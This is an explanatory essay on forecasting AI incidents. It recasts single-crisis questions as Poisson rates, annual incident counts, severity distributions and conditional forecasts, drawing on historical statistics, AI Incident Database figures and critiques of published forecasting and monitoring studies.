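# Recasting AI event questions as rates, distributions and conditional forecasts

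## Why forecasters replace a single event with a rate or a distribution

Recasting means replacing a question about whether or when one particular thing will happen (an event question) with a question about a count, a rate, a distribution, or a quantity that depends on a stated condition. Statisticians tried it on crimes around 1830 and on wars in the 1940s. Forecasters now do it with AI questions because the ones people most want answered tend to concern single events, such as "Will there be a major AI crisis by the end of 2031?", and a single event provides little evidence for making or checking a forecast.

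### The trouble with one crisis

Two people could agree on everything that will happen up to 2031 and still answer differently, because "major", "crisis" and even "AI" can each be defined in several ways. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probabilities, hosts a more precise version, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which requires at least 100 deaths and/or 1 billion US dollars of economic damage. Mantic's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* reproduces stricter terms written by a user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Under those terms, each death counts as 10 million dollars, while traditional software bugs, simple narrow models and damage that adds up over several incidents do not count. An exercise sheet from Stanford University (2025) requires the AI to have acted autonomously and without deliberate human guidance.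 A gang that steals a billion dollars with a chatbot's help would arguably satisfy the Manifold terms but would fail the Stanford ones.

Someone also has to judge what counts as damage. *Probability of AI caused disaster* is a post that compares Manifold and Metaculus questions. A reader asked in the comments whether it would count that the sudden popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had moved the technology sector by about 1 trillion dollars. The reply named two questions whose criteria did not explicitly exclude it.

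The forecast also depends on the threshold. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a probability of 80 percent for the question above and 40 percent for a matching question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths and/or $200 billion. An earlier copy of the first question had a median of 75 percent and a mean of 64 percent among 135 forecasters, so some of them must have given probabilities far below the median.

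The illustrative crisis in the worked examples is an AI incident that causes at least 1 billion US dollars of direct damage in the five years from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, though some definitions also include near misses. Direct damage excludes falls in share prices, and a single incident must reach the threshold on its own.

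Even with a precise definition, the forecaster has no past instances to count. The Metaculus question was still open in October 2025, which suggests that nothing had clearly met its terms by then. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) ranks phenomena by predictability. Those that science understands mechanistically rank highest, elections fall in the middle, and emerging technologies and their effects on society rank lowest. For this last group, experts disagree about the causes as well as the odds.

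The outcome of a single event is only weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives the illustrative crisis an 18 percent chance and another gives it 40 percent. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The two forecasters score 0.03 and 0.16 if the five years pass without a crisis, and 0.67 and 0.36 if it happens. Without a crisis, a third forecaster who had said zero would have beaten both. An onlooker who began evenly split between the first two should favour the first by only 58 to 42 after five years without a crisis, or the second by 69 to 31 after a crisis.

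If the two forecasters gave these same probabilities for a hundred independent questions of this kind, it would be easy to tell whose forecasts were better. The first would expect about 18 events and the second about 40, and chance would typically shift either total by only four or five. Better wording does not solve the single-case problem in scoring, because the question about the illustrative crisis would still resolve only once.

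### Five ways to change the question

A forecaster could replace the question about the illustrative crisis with a count, such as how many AI incidents the public incident databases will record in 2027, which anyone can check when the year is over. A count leaves out the size of each incident, so the forecaster may also want the severity distribution, which describes how harm is spread across incidents, and ask what fraction of them cost more than 1 billion dollars. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the crisis happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

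To estimate a base rate, the forecaster gathers past cases that seem similar enough to learn from (a reference class), perhaps earlier technologies in their first decades of wide use, and works out how often a loss on this scale followed within five years. For a conditional forecast, the forecaster estimates the losses to expect if something else happens first, such as companies letting AI systems make large payments without human approval by 2028.

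A distribution can still answer the original yes-or-no question. Mantic's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* reproduces a Manifold market on how much damage an AI system will cause within a three-day period by 2027, with six ranges of damage instead of yes or no. Traders put 64 percent on the lowest range, up to 100 deaths or 100 million dollars, and 5 percent on each of the three ranges above 1,000 deaths or 1 billion dollars. Adding those three gives a 15 percent chance of an event above that threshold. The market is tiny, and the figure deserves little weight as a forecast. The market's expected value is 142 thousand deaths or 142 billion dollars, and the 5 percent on the top range accounts for at least 136 thousand deaths or 136 billion dollars of that, an example of what statisticians call a heavy tail.

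### From a rate to the chance of an event

Forecasters usually convert a rate back into the probability of an event using the Poisson process, a model in which events occur independently at a given rate. The rate, written λ (lambda), is the expected number of events per unit of time. *Predictions of War Duration* (2025) gives the standard derivation, which starts from many occasions, each with a small chance of producing the event.

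Cut a period of length T into n short steps. The chance of an event in any one step is about λT/n, so the chance of none in that step is 1 − λT/n. Because the steps are independent, the chance of none in the whole period is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the steps shrink, the product settles at exp(−λT), and whatever remains is the chance of at least one event:

P(at least one event in time T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

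If the illustrative crisis has a rate of λ = 0.04 a year and T = 5 years, then λT = 0.2. The chance of no crisis is exp(−0.2), or about 0.819, and the chance of at least one is 18 percent. Using five yearly steps of 4 percent each gives 0.815 for the chance of no crisis, and sixty monthly steps give 0.8185, so the result quickly approaches exp(−0.2) as the steps get shorter. Of the 18 percent, about 16 points are the chance of exactly one crisis and just under 2 are the chance of two or more.

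The 0.04 is a working figure with no evidence behind it. Metaculus users evidently expect worse. Run backwards, the formula becomes λ = −ln(1 − p)/T, and their 80 percent in October 2025, with a little over six years to go, corresponds to about 0.26 events a year. The 40 percent for the higher bar corresponds to about 0.08. (Their question also admits events that kill 100 people and cost little, so the comparison is loose.)

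Crises may not be independent, since a first one might provoke strict regulation or invite imitators, but neither would change the chance of a first crisis. A rate that changes during the five years is a more serious problem, because λT must then be replaced by the rate integrated over the whole period.

### Crimes, horse kicks and wars

The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet marvelled at how little French crime varied from year to year. His *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831; English translation 1984) reports that 6,988 people were accused before the higher criminal courts in 1826, and 6,929, 7,396 and 7,373 in the next three years. The courts condemned about 61 in every 100. Manslaughters numbered 241, 234, 227 and 231, although most followed unplanned brawls. From these figures he forecast about one accused person per 4,463 inhabitants for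 1830, with less confidence for each later year. If the number turned out very different while France seemed unchanged, he would conclude that some cause had changed without his noticing.

In an 1835 passage reproduced on the MacTutor website's page *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, Quetelet wrote that "We can tell beforehand how many will stain their hands with the blood" of others, provided the causes stay the same. In the preface to the 1842 English edition of *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, he reported some 7,000 to 8,000 people accused each year for about twelve years. These totals were steady, but they varied more than a Poisson process would produce, an early case of what is called overdispersion. Around a mean of 7,171, a Poisson process typically varies by about 85, whereas his first four totals differ from the mean by 180 to 245. Quetelet also conceded that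 his figures covered only crimes the courts knew about, and that they were useless unless the known share stayed roughly constant.

In *Law of Small Numbers* (1898), Ladislaus Bortkiewicz studied events so rare that most of his records contained none. One short section covers soldiers in fourteen Prussian army corps who died from horse kicks between 1875 and 1894. For the simplest test, he excluded four corps with an unusual make-up. One of them had 30 cavalry squadrons instead of the normal 20, which presumably meant more horses and so more exposure, the amount of activity in which the event could occur. The other ten corps had 122 deaths over twenty years, a rate of 0.61 per corps per year. At that rate, the Poisson formula predicts at least one death in 46 percent of the 200 corps-years, and 91 of them had one or more.

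Bortkiewicz had begun with all fourteen corps, and the Poisson distribution fit closely there too. MacTutor's *Ladislaus Josephowitsch Bortkiewicz* says he was the first to note that rare events in a large population follow the Poisson pattern even when their probabilities differ. This is useful for AI because no two systems carry quite the same risk.

In *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, Richardson (1944) analyzed wars much as Bortkiewicz had analyzed the corps, although wars seem a far less promising subject because governments start them on purpose. He took a list compiled by the scholar Quincy Wright and found 299 outbreaks in the 432 years from 1500 to 1931, or 0.69 a year. He then sorted the years by how many wars began in each and compared the counts with those expected under a Poisson distribution.

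| Events in the unit | Corps-years, horse-kick deaths | Poisson expectation | Years, outbreaks of war | Poisson expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 108.7 | 223 | 216.2 |
| 1 | 65 | 66.8 | 142 | 149.7 |
| 2 | 22 | 20.2 | 48 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 15 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.1 |

Based on a statistical test, Richardson attributed the differences in the war columns to chance. A teaching slide, University of Notre Dame's *Example of Poisson Distribution*, repeats the calculation for 307 wars in 458 years. A rate of 0.67 wars per year implies that at least one war begins in 49 percent of years, and the observed figure was 47 percent.

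Richardson had the same trouble with definitions as the people who write AI questions. Wright selected wars for his list by legality and political importance, which Richardson considered matters of opinion. The list also included the First World War both as a whole and in parts, so Richardson had to choose, and he counted it as five wars. He had almost finished his own list before he saw Wright's. His sorted conflicts by the number of deaths, which people can usually establish within a factor of three, and it included 63 conflicts with roughly 3,200 to 32,000 dead between 1820 and 1929. The two lists disagreed on many entries, yet 63 of the 110 years in Richardson's list had no outbreak, close to the expected 62.0. In the illustrative crisis, a dollar threshold serves the same purpose as Richardson's death count.

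Richardson rejected the Poisson law for longer periods. In 54-year blocks, the number of outbreaks ranged from 16 to 54, whereas a constant rate would give about 37 in each. He explained that single years are too small a sample to reveal a slow change in the rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) calls his model stationary, meaning that the rules generating wars do not change over time. This assumption is the one most likely to fail for AI, which changes within months, and a short record that fits the Poisson law well is poor evidence that the assumption holds.

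None of the three men could predict individual cases. Quetelet could expect about 230 manslaughters in a year without knowing who would commit them. He wrote that his results could not be applied to a given individual, just as a mortality table cannot fix the date of that person's death. Bortkiewicz could not predict which corps would lose a man next. Richardson noted that his impersonal account was far from the popular belief that one or two named people cause a war, and he was uneasy about what the probabilities meant. To interpret them, a historian would have to either imagine an infinite collection of wars from which the real ones were a random sample, or hold degrees of belief that obeyed numerical rules. Richardson admitted that he had difficulties with both.

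### Getting back to the first question

Anyone who recasts an event question should therefore explain whether the new answer can be converted back into an answer to the original question, and what added assumptions that requires. A rate of crises is easy to convert. If the rate holds steady at 0.04 a year, the probability of at least one crisis in five years is 18 percent.

A forecaster who starts from a count of incidents also needs the fraction that reach 1 billion dollars to get a rate for the illustrative crisis. Suppose databases record 400 AI incidents a year. If one in 10,000 reaches that size, the rate is again 0.04. Measuring such a small fraction directly would take tens of thousands of incidents, so in practice the forecaster has to assume a shape for the severity distribution. A forecaster who uses a base rate has to assume that AI belongs in the same class as the chosen past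 cases, and no calculation can settle whether it does.

A conditional forecast applies only if its scenario holds. To calculate the overall probability of a crisis, the forecaster needs the chance of a crisis if the scenario holds, the chance if it does not, and the probability of the scenario itself. If these are 30, 10 and 40 percent, the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 18 percent. Molly recommends this arithmetic for drawing out what experts already believe, and gives the example of an expert who first says 10 percent, then works through a related event and arrives at 13 percent. The expert learned nothing new about the world in between, so the first figure cannot have fully reflected what the expert believed.

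## Forecasting how many AI incidents are recorded each year

The number of AI incidents recorded in a year depends on what the people who maintain the record accept as an incident, and it keeps changing long after the year ends. So although a count looks like the easiest replacement for an event question to check, the forecaster can't settle the forecast just by looking up the total when the year ends.

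### What goes into the count

Most annual totals come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive launched in 2020. Its editors work from press articles, court filings and other public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. A report is a source document about the event, and an incident ID is the record the editors write to summarize it. Many reports can share one ID. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes an archive of more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. The annual totals count incidents, so ten articles about one crash add only one to the year's total.

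To qualify, an event must be specific, and its harm must be unlikely to have happened in the same way without the AI system. A court filing with invented citations qualifies, but a chatbot outage normally does not, even if thousands of users complain. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors count a case where a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A danger that has not yet produced an event, such as a newly discovered weakness in a type of model, goes into a separate category called issues.

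Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins is harder. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. When the same system fails repeatedly in similar ways, they can file the later cases as variants of a known incident, or give them their own IDs if merging them would hide something important. A coordinated disinformation campaign can have one ID for the whole operation and another for a single episode within it. Forecasting the count therefore partly means forecasting how editors will decide such cases.

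*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, are hazards. A robotaxi narrowly missing a cyclist could therefore be an incident under the AIID's definition but a hazard under the OECD's.

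Their definition of a serious incident covers a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a similarly serious violation of rights or damage to property. It sets no dollar threshold and leaves each jurisdiction to judge what is serious. Because a single death would qualify, even a count of serious incidents would consist mostly of events much smaller than the illustrative crisis, which would surely qualify too.

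The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026. The AIID had 362 for all of 2025. Because counts differ this much between databases, a forecast of "the number of AI incidents" means little unless it names the database.

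### A total that keeps moving

In the AI Index series, the AIID's annual count stayed below 100 until 2022, reached 233 in 2024, and then rose 55 percent to 362 in 2025. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, gives similar growth of about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024.

Stanford HAI warns that the database is continually updated, including for past years, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) carries the same warning. The revisions can be large. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists the 148 IDs that the AIID added from May to July 2026, many of them for older events. The first 122 include 72 incidents from 2026, 37 from 2025 and four from 2024, and the rest are older or undated. The AI Index presumably took its 2025 figure of 362 before those 37 were added, and including them would raise it to 399.

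This could easily make a question on a forecasting platform ambiguous. If the question were whether the AIID would record more than 375 incidents for 2025, someone using the AI Index would resolve it as no, while someone counting the records in August 2026 would probably resolve it as yes. The question has to specify the date on which to read the total.

The question also has to specify incidents that happened in the year, not records added in the year. Atherton reported in an earlier roundup that AI Incident Database IDs had reached 1361 by the end of January 2026, and by mid-November the database showed an incident numbered 1828. If the May to July batch is typical, only about 60 percent of the 467 IDs added in those nine and a half months concern events in 2026.

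### From past counts to a forecast

Bortkiewicz's corps lost men to horse kicks at a roughly constant rate. AI incident counts grow quickly, so forecasters use Poisson regression, which lets the expected count change over time. In the simplest version, the expected count in year t is

μ(t) = exp(a + bt)

and it grows by a factor of exp(b) each year. If the expected count is μ, the chance of recording exactly y incidents is exp(−μ) × μ^y / y!. The forecaster chooses the a and b that make the observed counts, taken together, as probable as possible. This comes down to two conditions. The fitted counts must add up to the same total as the observed ones, and the two totals must still match after each count is multiplied by its year number.

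One version of the AIID data has 98 incidents in 2022, 149 in 2023 and 215 in 2024. With those years numbered t = −1, 0 and 1, the counts add up to 462, and the total weighted by t is 215 − 98, or 117. The fitted counts, exp(a + bt), match both totals only when a = 4.99 and b = 0.389, which means growth of 48 percent a year. They are 99, 147 and 216, each within two of the recorded count. For 2025, where t = 2, the formula gives about 319 incidents.

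A forecast also needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual count with a stated probability. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so here the standard deviation is about 18. Ninety percent of outcomes should fall within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean, which gives a range of 290 to 349.

That range is too narrow if the counts are overdispersed, as Quetelet's crime totals were. The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which describes a Poisson process whose rate itself varies randomly from year to year. An election or a popular new product might push the rate of AI incidents above its trend. The variance becomes

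μ + αμ²

where α measures how much the rate varies. With α = 0.04, the rate typically strays 20 percent from its trend. The standard deviation for 2025 then rises from 18 to 66, and the 90 percent range widens to roughly 210 to 430. The extra term hardly matters when counts are small. At the 0.61 deaths a year of the horse-kick data, the same α would raise the variance by only 2.4 percent, so a good Poisson fit to rare events says little about how a count in the hundreds will behave. Quetelet's first four totals imply an α of about 0.001, equivalent to a crime rate that wandered by some 3 percent.

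Three counts are too few to estimate α or to determine the growth rate precisely. Even if the Poisson model is right, uncertainty in a and b widens the 2025 range to roughly 250 to 390. The same curve reaches about 2,240 by 2030, with a range of about 1,200 to 4,300. This range is wider because a small error in the growth rate compounds every year. Both ranges assume that growth stays exponential.

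Late in a year, a forecaster can also estimate the annual total by dividing the count so far by the share of incidents that had been recorded by the same month in earlier years. Booth reported that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. If that total was 233 and incidents are spread evenly over the year, this method gives a forecast of at least 280 for 2025.

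The scaled-up total tends to come out low when the share is taken from finished years, because those years include records that editors added long afterwards, while the current year does not have its late records yet. Copies of the database saved each past October would give a fairer share. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of reporting lag, but it measures the time from an incident to its first published report. It leaves out the wait between publication and entry into the database, which lasted years for some of the records in the May to July batch.

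### The forecast of November 2025

In November 2025 a team that had met at a forecasting hackathon published a much fuller model of the AIID counts. The team started with Poisson regression. They had noticed that recorded incidents rose sharply from about 2021, so they added a hinge that let the growth rate change in that year. They also let the curve bend slightly elsewhere and gave recent years more weight. A final step removed implausible dips so that the forecast could not begin with a decline.

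A second model divided each year's total among seven types of risk, giving extra weight to types whose share had recently surged. The team then obtained 90 percent intervals by running many simulations that varied the fitted curve, the growth of the total and the shares. The growth followed an overdispersed negative binomial process. The team scaled up the 2025 count because it covered only part of the year.

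The median forecast was 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, with an interval of about 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030. These medians grow by about 44 percent a year, doubling in a little under two years. Deliberate misuse was forecast to be the largest type in 2030, with a median of 691 incidents. Oddly, the model projected that misuse would fall from 83 incidents in 2024 to 76 in 2025, then rise about ninefold by 2030.

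The team tested the method by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time using only data from earlier years. The table also includes the real forecast for 2025.

| Year | Model's forecast | Count in the team's data | Count reported by Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | – |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | – |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 233 |
| 2025 | 302 | – | 362 |

### Scoring it

All three test forecasts were too low, by 7, 19 and 5 percent. An unbiased method would be too low three times in a row only one time in eight, so this is a mild warning of bias. The model's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple baseline that scaled up the average of the last three years by recent growth. But the baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, and the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024, when the baseline forecast was 160 incidents.

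The tests also slightly overstated the model's accuracy. The version tested on 2022 already included the 2021 change in growth, which the team had added after seeing data from later years. At the end of 2021, nobody could have known that growth would change that year and continue at the new pace.

A more serious problem is that the team used the same three years to set the interval's width and to test it. The team adjusted a setting that controls how uncertain growth is until the 90 percent intervals contained the true counts for all three years. At a setting of about 0.60, the interval for 2023 missed the true count of 149, but at the chosen 0.686 the interval included it. The team called the result well calibrated and slightly conservative, but success on years used for tuning cannot confirm that. Even without the tuning, three years would be weak evidence. An interval that contains 90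 percent of outcomes has a 73 percent chance of containing three in a row, and one that contains only 70 percent still has a 34 percent chance.

No test covered forecasts more than one year ahead, so the interval for 2030 depends on the model's assumptions. Its upper end is twice its lower end, compared with more than three times for the three-point curve above. The team's additional years of data justify some narrowing, but most of those years came before the hinge and provide little information about the growth rate since. The forecast rise is also partly an assumption. The team acknowledged that the model lets incidents increase indefinitely, although growth would probably level off once AI is in use nearly everywhere.

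The headline forecast was that incidents would increase 6 to 11 times by 2030. The team calculated these multiples by dividing the ends of the 2030 interval by 215, which it described as the figure for 2025. But its table gives 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median for 2025. Starting from 302, the increase is about 4 to 8 times. The yearly forecasts are unaffected, but a reader who applied the headline multiples to the true 2025 count would expect far too many incidents in 2030.

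The team forecast 302 incidents for 2025 before the year had ended. The AI Index recorded 362, which would make the forecast 17 percent too low and the fourth to be too low. However, the team and the AI Index count incidents slightly differently. For 2024, the team's total was 215 and the AI Index's was 233.

That gap probably comes from how the team prepared its data. The team matched each AIID incident with a risk label from a separate classification developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and incidents without a label probably dropped out. The seven types in its table add up to exactly 215 for 2024 and 149 for 2023, as they would if the totals included only labelled incidents. Corrected dates or merged records could also account for a few of the missing incidents. Late additions cannot explain the gap, because the AI Index had already published a count of 233 in its 2025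 edition, months before the team's forecast, and late additions would have made the team's later figure higher.

If the same share of incidents lacked labels in 2025, the AI Index figure of 362 corresponds to about 334 on the team's count, and the forecast was about 10 percent too low. That is a respectable result for a quantity that rose by half in a year, but the three-point curve came closer without using any data from 2025. It gave 319, within 5 percent of the adjusted figure. One year is too little evidence to show that the simpler method is better, but the hinge, the weights and the part-year adjustment did not visibly improve the forecast of the total. Both forecasts are less accurate if the 37 records added later are included.

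A fair test of the 438 forecast for 2026 would therefore count the labelled incidents dated in 2026, using a copy of the database saved on a date chosen in advance. Early 2027 is the natural choice because the count will have had about as long to settle as the published totals for 2024 and 2025 had.

### What the total leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of the total would contain very little information about any one incident. In 2026 the AIID gave separate IDs to two Florida scams in which fraudsters used AI-generated images of lost dogs to demand payment for vet bills. It gave one ID to a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used AI voice-changing software and, according to prosecutors, took at least $28 million from over 20,000 people. The dog scams therefore add two to the annual count, while the romance scam adds one, as does a crash in Japan in which an autonomous bus hit a stone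 wall and injured no one.

Annual totals also omit details about timing. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event or, in a long episode, by the first harm. The Taiwanese gang began creating fake dating profiles in 2022, so a case that prosecutors brought in 2026 may belong in the 2022 total. Readers also can't tell from a total of 362 whether incidents occurred about once a day or in clusters, or which month had the worst one.

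For the illustrative crisis, the most important limitation of the annual count is that it ignores the size of incidents. If the crisis had happened in 2025, it would have raised that year's total from 362 to 363. A 44 percent annual rise in recorded incidents means a 44 percent rise in the rate of billion-dollar incidents only if the fraction of incidents that reach that size stays constant.

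## What a rise in recorded incidents does and does not show

Recorded incidents can rise because AI systems cause harm more often each time someone uses them, because people use them more, or because more of the harm gets into the record. The count is the product of all three:

recorded count = r × E × s

Here r is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, E is the exposure, and s is the share of harmful events that someone reports and an editor records.

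Suppose people use a chatbot a billion times in one year, and two uses in every million cause harm. That makes 2,000 harmful events, and if 5 percent of them reach a database, the count is 100. The next year, people use it two billion times, a safer version causes harm in only one use per million, and closer press coverage raises the recorded share to 10 percent. There are again 2,000 harmful events, but the count doubles to 200 even though the risk per use has halved.

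The AIID's totals grew by about 48 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. They could have grown at a similar rate without any system becoming more dangerous if use had grown by 35 percent a year and the share of incidents that were recorded had grown by 10 percent a year.

An insurer that charges by the mile needs to know the rate r, but the chance of the illustrative crisis depends on r × E, because more use creates more opportunities for a disaster even if each use is safer. A forecaster who divides incident counts by exposure therefore has to multiply by exposure again before estimating the chance of a crisis.

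### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these factors with methods that epidemiologists use on late and incomplete case reports. They start with nowcasting, estimating the current count before all the reports have come in. They use older incidents to work out what share the press had reported after one month, two months and so on, then divide each recent month's count by the share that should have appeared by now. If the press reports 40 percent of incidents within a month, eight reported incidents from the latest month suggest an eventual count of 20.

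For deepfakes since 2021, the median reporting delay was one day, and 97.7 percent of incidents had a report within four months. The team therefore adjusted only the last four months, and never by more than a factor of five. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days, and the team adjusted the last six months.

The correction works only if delays stay about the same, but deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to surface. The median delay of one day is also too short to include the wait for a database entry, so the correction presumably covers only the wait for a news report.

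The simplest way to correct for exposure is to divide by it. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and the AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents in that time, or 1.67 per million miles. Dividing by miles removes E but leaves r × s, so this is a rate of recorded incidents, not of harmful ones. Some of the 39 happened outside California, where Abraham and colleagues had no mileage data. They compare the figure with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but rightly warn against reading much into the comparison.

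For deepfakes, the team corrected for exposure and media attention together in one regression:

log(μ) = log(E) + a + b₁t + b₂t² + cM

In this equation, μ is the expected number of incidents in a month, t is the date, and M is the level of Google searches for "deepfake". Because the coefficient on log(E) is fixed at 1, doubling the exposure E doubles the expected count. The terms in t allow incidents per unit of exposure to change over time, and c measures the effect of attention.

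The estimate of c was 0.633. When searches rose by one standard deviation, about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, the expected count rose by a factor of exp(0.633), or 1.88. But the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and its standard error is consistent with anything from a 15 percent fall to a fourfold rise. Incidents may also cause searches. Fake images of the singer Taylor Swift drew worldwide attention in January 2024 because they were a serious incident, so adjusting for attention removes some of that real harm from the count along with the effect of publicity.

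### Self-driving cars and the mandatory record

The team made these corrections to sort each month into one of six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic. A type of harm can have no evidence of occurring, be rare, be expanding rapidly, be endemic without effective controls, be endemic with them, or be rare because the controls work. Each phase would call for a different government response, ranging from monitoring to audits and mandatory reporting. Under the team's rules, the phase depends on how far the month's figure is from the average and how steeply it has been rising over three months.

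The team had an unusual chance to test the method on self-driving cars, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, whether or not a journalist notices. The team compared these reports with the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The paper gives that period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74.

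The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

A perfect match was never possible, though. The AIID had at most four incidents in a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The AIID series also included incidents from other states and an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Even if the AIID had recorded a random sample of about one collision in twelve, and the DMV total typically varied by about five a month, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The observed 0.123 is still well below that.

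The phases agreed in 13 of the 85 months, or 15.3 percent. Chance alone would produce 9.7 percent, given how often each phase appeared in each record. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The rules caused part of this failure. They place every month without an AIID incident in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". That covers 46 of the 85 months, and no month in the DMV record falls into that phase, so the two records could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. Counting only those months would raise kappa to about 0.15, which is still weak.

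The most telling disagreement between collision reports and the AIID followed an accident in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average for self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months, even though a large fleet had stopped operating. The rise was well within what chance could produce, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a spike in press coverage.

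Raw AIID counts were flat over the four years with mileage data, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Over 48 months, this would cut the rate roughly in half. The paper suggests that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance would have produced a trend at least this steep, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The data are also compatible with a rise of almost one incident per million miles over the period. They show that flat counts don't imply flat risk, but not that the cars became safer.

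### Deepfakes and a substitute for exposure

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so the team instead used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing website where programmers can bookmark a project by giving it a star. It added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, applying a half-life of 24 months so that a two-year-old star counts half as much as a new one. The total is meant to track how many usable tools are in circulation.

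A GitHub star does not show that anyone used the tool, or how often, and the index does not cover commercial services. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour around the start of 2026, none of which would be reflected in GitHub stars. The team also rescaled its index to run from 10 to 100. Because the regression depends on ratios, this fixes the highest exposure at ten times the lowest, however much the star counts actually varied.

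The data covered 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. For each month, the team calculated the difference between the logarithms of the recorded count and the count the regression predicted. It then used an algorithm to divide the series of differences wherever its average level shifted. The main break came in March 2022, after which the differences stayed above their earlier level for 43 months. Raw counts remained near zero throughout 2022 and surged only in 2023, so the adjusted series appeared to show the change about a year before the raw counts did.

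The date is less certain than this suggests. The break moved to February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and to September 2021 with a half-life of 24 months. The algorithm also has a penalty setting that controls how readily it adds a break. With a lower penalty, the signal rose in October 2021 only to its level before mid-2020, and did not clearly exceed that level until January 2023, when the raw counts surged too. A lasting rise sometime between late 2021 and early 2023 seems well supported, but the claim of an early warning does not.

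It is also unclear whether risk, use or reporting rose. The regression includes a curved time trend, which can absorb a steady increase in risk and keep it out of the gap between the recorded and predicted counts. That gap could also jump because people used each tool more, or because reporting changed in ways that search interest does not capture. From February to September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period the algorithm identified, yet the adjusted signal was almost back to its average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the exposure index had grown faster than the incidents.

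The team also compared the signal before and after 22 policies and other events. It fell sharply after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002) and rose sharply after Facebook launched a deepfake detection contest in December 2019 (p = 0.006). The team takes the fall as evidence that platforms' actions can work. But despite the small p-values, there were far too few incidents to judge a policy by. The AIID was recording only about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so the expected number in each three-month comparison period was less than one.

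### Expert judgment instead of automatic triggers

Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know a technology should decide which phase it is in, using the statistics as one input. Their results provide good reasons not to rely on a formula alone. In the self-driving data, moving one threshold to half a standard deviation above the average shifts 26 of 128 months from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated". The main results put 10 percent of months in the unmitigated phase, but the sensitivity check puts 30 percent there at the paper's stated threshold. The 43 months of elevated deepfake risk count as mitigated under the six-phase rules and unmitigated under a simpler set of three. Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to produce a lasting reduction.

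They also worry about how readily the public accepts such labels. In February 2026, an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study.

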